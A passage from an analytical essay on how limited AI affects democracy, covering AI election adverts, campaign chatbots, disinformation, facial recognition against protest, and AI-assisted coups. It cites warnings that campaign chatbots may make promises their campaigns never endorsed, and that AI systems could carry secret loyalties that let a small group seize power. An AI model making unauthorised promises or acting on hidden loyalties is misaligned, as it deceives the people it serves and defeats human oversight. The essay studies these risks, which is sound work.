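Spending on AI-made political adverts has since grown. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 such adverts for the 2026 American midterms by October, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) gives a later estimate of at least $187 million. More than 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Analysts concluded that the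 adverts had made little difference, but this was their opinion, and some candidates might have done worse without them.

Many of the adverts were also absurd, including one that showed Democrats in bronze armour hiding inside a Trojan horse. Such adverts are poor evidence about a chatbot that answers a voter's objections one by one. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, reports that campaigns increasingly use chatbots of this kind and warns that the chatbots may make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

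Suppose a campaign's chatbot held a conversation with 5% of the electorate, as effectively as the chatbots in the experiments did. Average agreement across all voters would shift by about 0.6 points if the conversations took place just before polling day, but only about 0.1 points would remain if they took place the previous winter. Even the larger shift would matter only in a very close contest.

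False content might do harm without changing an election. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, assessed 112 items that fact-checkers had linked to AI. They judged that 66 had little or no potential for harm, most often because too few people believed them or the subject was trivial. The other 46 could contribute to serious harms such as fraud, illness or violent unrest. These judgments concern potential harm, and the fact-checkers were certain AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases.

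Averages can also hide rare but serious effects. In 2024, after a teenager murdered three girls in the English town of Southport, a false story that the attacker was an asylum seeker helped start riots across the country. The rioters were far too few to show up in a survey of public opinion. The riots didn't need AI, but AI makes such stories easier to produce and illustrate.

Bales also worries that people will stop believing true information. Simon and Altay cite a review of studies covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. This is compatible with the persuasion experiments, since doubting a strange headline is easier than checking a statistic in the middle of an argument. If excessive doubt is the bigger problem, constant warnings about AI fakes could make it worse.

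This evidence gives limited support to the accumulative models. AI can change people's minds for a while, but there is no sign yet that it has made a society unable to agree on basic facts. A temporary effect could still have lasting consequences if it decided a close election and the winner then made it impossible to be voted out.

### When inequality becomes lasting rule

Ngo asks whether inequality could leave some groups permanently without power, and notes that this doesn't seem to have happened so far. Slaves, women and colonised peoples began with little power, and their treatment has improved over the last few centuries. He thinks this was mostly because some members of the elite objected on moral grounds and the public supported them, even when change required great sacrifice. Britain spent a great deal to end the slave trade, and the United States fought a civil war.

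AI could make inequality much worse by reducing the value of most people's skills, similar to how engines took away almost all the economic value of horses. But the world would probably also become much richer, and poor people who kept their political power could use it to demand a share. Ngo therefore treats inequality mainly as a danger to political freedom. Inequality threatens the long-term future if it helps a small group take control and keep it. This group could be smaller if AI did more of the work of keeping control, and in the extreme case a single dictator might rule the world indefinitely. A dictator with no realistic chance of being overthrown could treat people much worse than most dictators dare to.

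Ngo assumes change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the AI in his argument would be transformative. To stay in control, a dictator has to find opponents, use force against them and keep the state running. The question for limited AI is how much of this work it could take over.

### How surveillance affects protest

Limited AI helps repressive governments most by finding their opponents. A facial recognition system is narrow, but it can search for one person among millions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that such systems give governments more power over their citizens by telling them more about those citizens. They cite Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who counted 75 countries using AI for surveillance in 2019. Many of those countries were democracies, so the technology evidently doesn't create a dictatorship by itself.

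The best evidence of facial recognition's effect on unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of government contracts for the technology with data on local unrest. They found that local governments bought more of it after unrest. This makes its effect hard to measure, because the places that buy the most also have the most protest.

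Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but not how much a government has spent on cameras. Weather that usually encouraged protest led to less protest in places that had bought more facial recognition. They also found that companies with government contracts went on to develop more new software, both for the state and for commercial customers, so spending on repression funded innovation that made repression easier.

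This is good evidence that a narrow system can help an existing government suppress protest, but it doesn't show that the government will last longer. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions, despite some of the most extensive surveillance in the world. The police used that surveillance to trace some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

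Insiders are a greater threat to most dictators than crowds are. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed more than two thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. To make a dictator secure, AI would have to watch generals and ministers as well as crowds. It might be quite good at that, since it can read messages and track movements, but the people running the system would then be well placed to mount a coup themselves.

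### Replacing the people who might refuse

Rulers depend on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. In October 1989 East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991 a Soviet special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a loyal AI workforce could remove this safeguard. It also warns that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that an army or government later adopts.

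AI could make a plot more likely to succeed without replacing everyone involved. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 participants, 37% with 100, and 90% with 10. A tool that did most of the planning, hacking and surveillance could therefore make a hopeless plot feasible just by reducing the number of people needed.

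Keeping power takes more people than seizing it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and a huge network of informers in a country of 16 million. Software that recognises faces, listens to calls and reads messages could now do much of the watching, and drones could do some of the killing. But people still have to make arrests, guard prisons, repair the drones, collect taxes and keep the electricity on. Current AI can do little of the physical work and can't be trusted to run a ministry. The people who do these jobs can strike, leak information or work badly.

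Limited AI could therefore make a coup easier to hide and a dictatorship cheaper to run, but a ruler would still need many people to cooperate. AI systems that removed that need could do most paid work, so they would no longer be limited. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that matches or surpasses top human experts at the skills useful for seizing power. Some limited systems may reach that level first in fields such as hacking. An AI developer could train its models to refuse to help with a coup, though this wouldn't stop a government that built its own models.

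### Large harms and permanent harms

Humanity can recover from a pandemic, so a dictatorship that killed far fewer people could still do more harm overall if it never ended. The comparison depends on how long the dictatorship actually lasts. If a disaster halves a country's income for 10 years, it costs the equivalent of five years' income. A bad government that lowers income by 2% would need 250 years to do as much damage. A more brutal government would need less time, but the general argument for giving priority to permanent harms assumes that a harm can last for many generations.

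The evidence mostly concerns harms that societies can reverse, at least in part. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over the false accusations of benefit fraud and set up a scheme to compensate the parents, though money couldn't restore the years they had lost. Kasirzadeh cites Poland, where the authorities used the spyware Pegasus against their critics. The governing party lost power after the 2023 election, and the new parliament opened an inquiry. Pegasus isn't AI, but the case shows that a government that abuses surveillance can still lose office if elections remain competitive.

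There is much less evidence of permanent harm. Beraja and colleagues' results cover only a few years. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, so a very repressive government can survive for generations, but North Korea is only one country and its government has survived mostly without AI. No government has ever ruled the whole world, and a smaller dictatorship has neighbours that can defeat it, outcompete it or shelter its opponents.

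This is only mildly reassuring. Governments have used modern facial recognition for little more than a decade, so it is still hard to tell a dictatorship that AI will make permanent from one that will fall.
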